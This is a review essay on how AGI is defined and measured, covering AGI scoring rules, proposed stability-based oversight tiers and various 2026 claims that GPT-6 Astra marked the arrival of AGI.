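|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |

The system's geometric mean would rise more if it went from remembering nothing to remembering 1% of what it should than if it went from 1% to 100%. A single lucky answer on a memory test could therefore change the result greatly.

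Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, seeks a compromise by averaging the results of a range of rules for combining scores, from the simple average to ones that penalize low scores more than the geometric mean does. This reduces GPT-5's score from 58%, the total in an earlier version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, to 24%. The geometric mean alone gives 16%, and would be zero if Fourati didn't replace any zero with a millionth of full marks. The result is very sensitive to this choice, since replacing zeros with 1% instead would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 39%.

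GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which Fourati points out is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because there is no particular reason to expect a score on one kind of puzzle to equal a score for ten kinds of ability.

The lowest domain score should decide whether a system is AGI, because the definition requires a system to match an educated adult's versatility. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also reads the standard as requiring parity across the whole profile. The simple average is the best rule for measuring how much of the list a system has completed.

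The geometric mean is a poor choice for either question because a zero in any ability makes the overall score zero, even though a missing ability matters more when other abilities depend on it. A deaf professor who uses sign language could score zero for auditory processing, and therefore zero overall, despite obviously having general intelligence.

### Intelligence as a stable cluster

Brett Reynolds of Humber Polytechnic starts from this dependence in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a reply published the same month. Reynolds borrows the term "homeostatic property cluster" from the philosophy of science. The standard example is a biological species, whose members share many traits because mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. On this view, general intelligence includes a set of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working together when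 conditions change.

Reynolds criticizes the AGI score for weighting abilities equally even though some support others. Reynolds also argues that a single test cannot show whether an ability lasts. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% tomorrow in a new session.

Reynolds suggests weighting the abilities using evidence about how strongly each is associated with general intelligence in people, along with judgments about which abilities depend on which. An illustrative set of weights gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%. Memory storage gets only 7%, less than hearing, although Reynolds argues that a system without it lacks something essential. These weights make the problem of the missing memory slightly worse, because the system with perfect scores except for memory storage would get 93% instead of 90%. GPT-5 would get about 64% instead of 57%.

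Reynolds relies on three stability measures to catch it, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Profile stability** compares a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses before and after a change, such as a week's delay, reworded questions or the loss of a tool. If r is the average correlation between the patterns, the index is (1 + r)/2. Halving every score leaves the pattern intact, so evaluators must report the change in overall level too.
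- **Durable learning** is the share of newly taught material that a system retains after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week, in new sessions without tools.
- **Error decay** measures whether a system improves over several attempts, usually five, with feedback. It multiplies the fractional fall in errors by one minus the share of the ups and downs that went the wrong way. If error rates are 80%, 40%, 60%, 20% and 20%, errors fall by 75% overall, while 20 of the 100 points of movement are in the wrong direction. The index is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6.

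The combined index is the geometric mean of the three stability scores, so a system with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.55. Reynolds lets strength in one kind of stability partly make up for weakness in another, but wants a serious weakness to count heavily. Because it is a geometric mean, the index is sensitive to small differences near zero. A system that retained 1% of what it learned could score at most 0.22, while one that retained 10% could score up to 0.46.

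### Three proposed tiers of oversight

Reynolds combines the weighted score and the stability measures into three governance tiers. A tier's requirements apply only when a system passes every gate in that tier.

| Tier | Weighted score | Combined stability | Other gates | What it would trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: enhanced monitoring | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | None | Quarterly assessments and transparency reports |
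| B: safety review | Above 75% | Above 0.85 | Durable learning above 0.7 after 72 hours | Independent audits, outside attempts to provoke failures, and publication of results |
| C: general-purpose designation | Above 90% | Above 0.9 | All three stability measures above human-based levels, not yet set | Deployment restrictions, alignment testing and a study of effects on society |

None of these gates is based on data from AI systems. Reynolds calls them illustrative and says regulators should set them only after measuring many models. The weights are partly based on human test data, but the exact percentages are also illustrative. As a rough guide for durable learning, Reynolds suggests that people might retain 85% of some material after a day and 70% after a week.

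In one of Reynolds' examples, a system with a score of 55% and a stability of 0.91 triggers no extra review because its abilities are too narrow. That makes sense for identifying general intelligence but is questionable as a safety rule. To reach 0.91, the system must retain at least 75% of what it learns, even if its other two stability measures are perfect. Such a system could become much more capable after its assessment, which is a reason to watch it closely.

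The tiers would also miss a powerful system with poor memory. With Reynolds' weights, GPT-5 would pass the 60% gate for Tier A, but its lack of memory storage would almost certainly keep it below the stability gate. A successor with the same weakness could be extremely good at breaking into computers and still not trigger any tier. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that AI capable of cyberwarfare or of engineering a pandemic could arrive before AGI. The tiers could therefore supplement, but not replace, rules about particular dangers, such as OpenAI's cyber threshold.

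Reynolds argues that requiring both breadth and stability makes the system harder to game, because a company could not reach a high tier by training for the test or adding fragile tools. But a company facing audits and restrictions would usually prefer a low tier. It could stay there by erasing its model's memory between sessions, or by selling the memory as a separate product.

The theory makes testable predictions. For example, Reynolds predicts that if two systems have overall scores within five points of each other but stability scores at least 0.2 apart, the more stable one will do better on long tasks and perform more consistently within six months of use. If it did not, the stability measures would have little practical value.

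### Whether 57% means halfway to AGI

Adam Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI" in an article to which Hendrycks contributed. The description is accurate if it means that GPT-5 earned about half the available points. If it means that half the work is done, it assumes that each remaining point will take about as much work as those already earned, which Khoja and Hiscott's own analysis contradicts.

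Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps, including those in vision, hearing and speed. But they think memory storage will take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, because current models cannot keep learning after training. By their account, steady progress is enough to gain 33 of GPT-5's 43 missing points, and the other ten depend on this breakthrough, whose timing nobody can predict.

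Khoja nevertheless gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Even with full marks everywhere else, that model would need more than half of the memory storage points, so the forecast depends heavily on when the breakthrough in memory storage comes. A straight line through GPT-4's score in March 2023 and GPT-5's in August 2025 would reach 95% in about September 2028. This gives the forecast little support, because the line has only two points and neither model scored any points for memory storage.

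Workarounds make it even harder to judge how far models are from AGI. A model can compensate for poor long-term memory by keeping a long record of recent work in its prompt, and for unreliable recall by searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they can make a model seem more general than it is. Long prompts are expensive, and they stop working well when a task needs weeks of context.

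People use notebooks and search engines too, so not every aid is a contortion. Reynolds proposes gradually removing the aid to tell the difference. If a system's retrieval score falls from 80% to 70% when part of its database is corrupted and to 65% with no database, the tool was extending an ability the system already had. If the score falls from 80% to 45% and then 20%, most of it depended on the tool. A customer whose database is always available might reasonably not care about this distinction, and for that customer a test without tools understates what the system can do.

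The AGI score also has a ceiling in every domain. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so neither the jump in FrontierMath results nor the solution of a Millennium Prize problem could have raised a newer model's mathematics score above GPT-5's. The ceiling is reasonable for a comparison with an educated adult, who could not have solved the problem either. But anyone using the score to track AI's mathematical ability would have seen no progress since August 2025.

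## Claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived

Some of the people who declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived used their own standards, and others gave no standard. None of them relied on Google DeepMind's protocol or the AGI score. The most widely read declaration came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### What OpenAI and Nvidia said about Astra

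OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's official account did not use the term and listed benchmark results instead, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The Next Web also reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which the article describes as systems generally smarter than humans. The charter actually refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

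Brockman's personal opinion was not a formal declaration of AGI, which could have had legal consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI and an expert panel verified the declaration (Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*).

Huang was less cautious, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the city "the birthplace of AGI". Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that an earlier version of Huang's post, since deleted, gave the number of chips as 300,000.

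Huang did not define AGI in the post. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep that value (Fortune, 2026). The billion-dollar standard was Fridman's, though Roytburg credits it to Huang. Huang also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World.

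Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied to the September post within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat" (Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). The objection is fair, because nothing in the post indicates what result would have proved it wrong. Nvidia sells AI chips and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That financial interest is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make Huang wrong.

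The strongest such evidence was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on it, and Astra, using the scaffold that preserved its reasoning, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it said a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, partly because the environments have fixed rules and clear endpoints. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark with the standard scaffold, with which Astra scored only 62.7%.

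### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus had set out his own standard in December 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, sort the tasks by the level of human ability they require:

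- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer searching questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- **The most proficient humans:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

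Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel that both sides accept will judge the results.

In a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That was his impression, not a ruling by the judges, and at least two tasks now look closer to being achieved than it suggests. AI-generated proofs increasingly come with computer-checked versions, although the bet's proposed test requires converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The judges may also have to decide whether the Navier–Stokes solution counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

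Roytburg presents the ten tasks as a concrete version of the "well-educated adult" standard in *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus helped to develop. But the bet is about ten months older than that paper, and very few educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The complaint has some merit, since a system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need to do two of the hardest four to pass. However, Marcus and Brundage describe eight successes only as strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail the test and still be AGI.

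### Forrester's "barely competent" AGI

Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, agreed with Huang that AGI had arrived but called it "just barely competent". Unlike Huang, it had published a definition, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Forrester expected AGI to come in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. A competent AGI works effectively in one domain under close supervision, carries out related tasks over several days, and recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

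Forrester gives Astra a clear pass on tool-building because it wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3. Astra barely passes on learning because it loses what it has learned when the session ends. Collaboration is its weakest area. It can clarify a goal through conversation, though not reliably, and it does not adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

Forrester's conclusion that Astra meets the definition is stronger than its evidence supports. By its own account, Astra barely passes two of the three criteria. Forrester also describes the software libraries alongside the 62.7% score, but ARC Prize reports them from a separate setup in which Astra could run code. And Forrester's stage requires competence in only one domain, which leaves out what most people mean by "general". Google DeepMind's scale uses the same name, Competent AGI, for a much higher standard, under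 which a system must match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

### The case in *Nature*

A more careful argument that AGI had arrived appeared on 2 February, seven months before Astra, in a *Nature* comment by the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that because people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, the same kind of evidence should count for machines.

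Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The four concluded that the best models had already reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third for AGI, because hardly any human reaches it. They also do not require perfection, a body or a human-like way of thinking.

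The argument depends heavily on the comparison with people, who are credited with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than an olympiad medal. This inference works for people partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who wins a medal in mathematics can almost certainly also remember a conversation from last week. GPT-5, by contrast, got full marks for mathematics on the AGI score and zero for memory storage. The tiers measure the difficulty of the tasks a system succeeds at, so they can fail to show that it lacks a basic ability.

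In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that high benchmark scores do not establish flexibility in unfamiliar situations, which they consider central to the original meaning of AGI. Their best evidence is a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while models answered confidently. Researchers could repeat that comparison with newer models. Some of their other evidence is weaker now. They discount AI solutions to Erdős problems partly because some of those problems are merely obscure, but that objection does not apply to Navier–Stokes, which is a well-known problem.

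Other critics think behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence for intelligence, or at least not enough. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table could answer any typed question without being intelligent, so how a system produces its answers is relevant. The example shows that good answers do not *define* intelligence, but they can still be evidence of it, especially when the problem is new and no table could plausibly contain the answer.

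Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that next-token prediction, the known mechanism of language models, explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain. Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but everything a computer program does comes from its mechanism, so it is hard to see how any program could meet this standard.

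Most of the remaining objections are about what "AGI" means. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, notes that the four academics define AGI by comparison with human tasks, then dismiss tasks that need a body as "anthropocentric bias". Will Conner objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals. The academics reply that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) rejects the question of whether AGI has arrived, arguing that human-level intelligence is a set of intertwined abilities and that the answer is partly yes and partly no.

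### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has also set milestones that do not use the word AGI. In October 2025, Sam Altman set goals of having an AI assistant that could do an intern's research work by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September, the day of Huang's post, OpenAI announced it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

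The measurements published with the announcement mostly show how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay. For every eight-hour workday of human labour, agents ran for 3.1 workdays, or 24.8 hours. Four agents running in parallel for a little over six hours each would produce that figure, whether or not anyone used their work. eWeek explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

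Success rates are closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI reports that these generally rose from January to July, based on an AI classifier's judgments of tasks whose outcomes it could establish. But the longest tasks for which OpenAI's text gives a specific figure would take a person four to eight hours, not a few days. A person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of that length. This is compatible with the definition, because an intern can need help. The larger problem is that the definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on help, so an agent that completed one multi-day task after dozens of corrections could arguably satisfy it.

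The 2028 milestone is even less precise. The automated researcher should be able to advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, but OpenAI gives no test for this. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output in August, so progress there would be a useful sign. OpenAI wrote both definitions, holds the data and announces the results. It does argue that the law should require companies to track such progress publicly, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules the same weekend (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

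### A way to judge the definitions

*DAF-AGI*, the framework that Aguilera Briones proposes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, is meant for exactly this situation. It does not offer another definition of AGI. An assessor rates an existing one as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Operationalizability:** could competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
- **Generality:** does the definition require breadth across areas fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions?
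- **Autonomy:** does it state whether a system must set its own goals? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Reference standard:** does it specify whom or what the system must match?
- **Stability:** will the same rule give comparable verdicts over time?

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. The audit has no score, because a financial interest does not make a definition wrong. Aguilera Briones also does not combine the five ratings into a total, because a total would hide the differences between definitions.

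The table applies the framework informally to Huang's post and Forrester's first stage.

| | Huang's post | Forrester's "competent AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Low: no test | Partial: describes abilities but sets no tasks or pass marks |
| Generality | Low: not mentioned | Low: one domain is enough |
| Autonomy | Low: not mentioned | Partial: allows close supervision but doesn't define it |
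| Reference standard | Low: none | Low: "effectively" has no comparison group |
| Stability | Low: no rule to apply again | Partial: published 13 months before the verdict, but loosely worded |
| Who wrote and certified it | Huang certified; there is no written definition | Forrester did both |
| Who gains | Nvidia sells the chips | Forrester sells advice on the subject |
| Outside check | None | None announced |

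Both claims have serious weaknesses, but readers can dispute Forrester's verdict criterion by criterion, while Huang's post contains nothing they can test. OpenAI, like Forrester, both wrote the definition and certified the result for its research intern, and it has a much more direct interest in the answer.

No one has independently tested the framework. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, so other assessors might give different ratings. Aguilera Briones also argues that settling on a definition for public use is partly a political choice, which accountable institutions should make alongside companies.

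### Indicators that do not need the word

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026) advises governments to prepare for several possible futures and to agree in advance on what evidence would make them reassess their plans. Its two examples of such evidence are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

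They also recommend following several indicators continuously:

- the length of task that agents can complete on their own;
- results on private benchmarks;
- researchers' own assessments of how much AI helps them;
- the automation of AI research inside companies, which they consider the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability.

The evidence needed depends on the decision. Safety measures should respond to new capabilities, but employment policy can wait for observed effects on jobs. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments would be too slow if powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s.

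The triggers are easier to use than a declaration of AGI, but they still need precise definitions. "Completing" a project could mean doing it once or nine times in ten, and "substantially automated" could mean that AI writes the code or that it also chooses the experiments. The review is a small example of the second ambiguity, since language models drafted most of its text while people directed, checked and revised it.

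The economist Basil Halperin suggests using inflation-adjusted interest rates as an indicator, which no AI company controls. If investors expected AI to raise economic growth by several percentage points, these rates should rise by roughly as much. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres, but Roytburg reports that Astra added little to the rise. But interest rates reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy, so they might not rise if a system matched human abilities but spread slowly.

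### Which disagreements are about facts

Definitions alone can move a forecast by decades. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median expert estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. The review also finds that people disagree about timelines even when they share a definition and the same data.

Several parts of the 2026 dispute are factual and can be tested. Marcus suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended work, and independent trials could show whether he is right. Tests could also show whether models still answer too confidently when evidence is poor, and how often OpenAI's agents finish tasks that take several days. OpenAI already has some of the data on how often its agents finish such tasks.

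By contrast, further tests of Astra cannot settle whether an AGI must set its own goals, remember what it learns from one session to the next, or think in a human-like way. They also cannot settle whether to judge Astra by the 62.7% or the 99.9%. Both scores are correct, and the choice depends on whether AGI means the model alone or the model with software its developer built to support it.

Some apparent disagreements about AGI are really about other questions. On the day Huang celebrated Astra, Pachocki published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Both men could be right, although The Next Web presents them as reading the same model differently. Pachocki's warning is about whether developers can control their systems, and it would be just as serious if everyone agreed that AGI was still years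 away.
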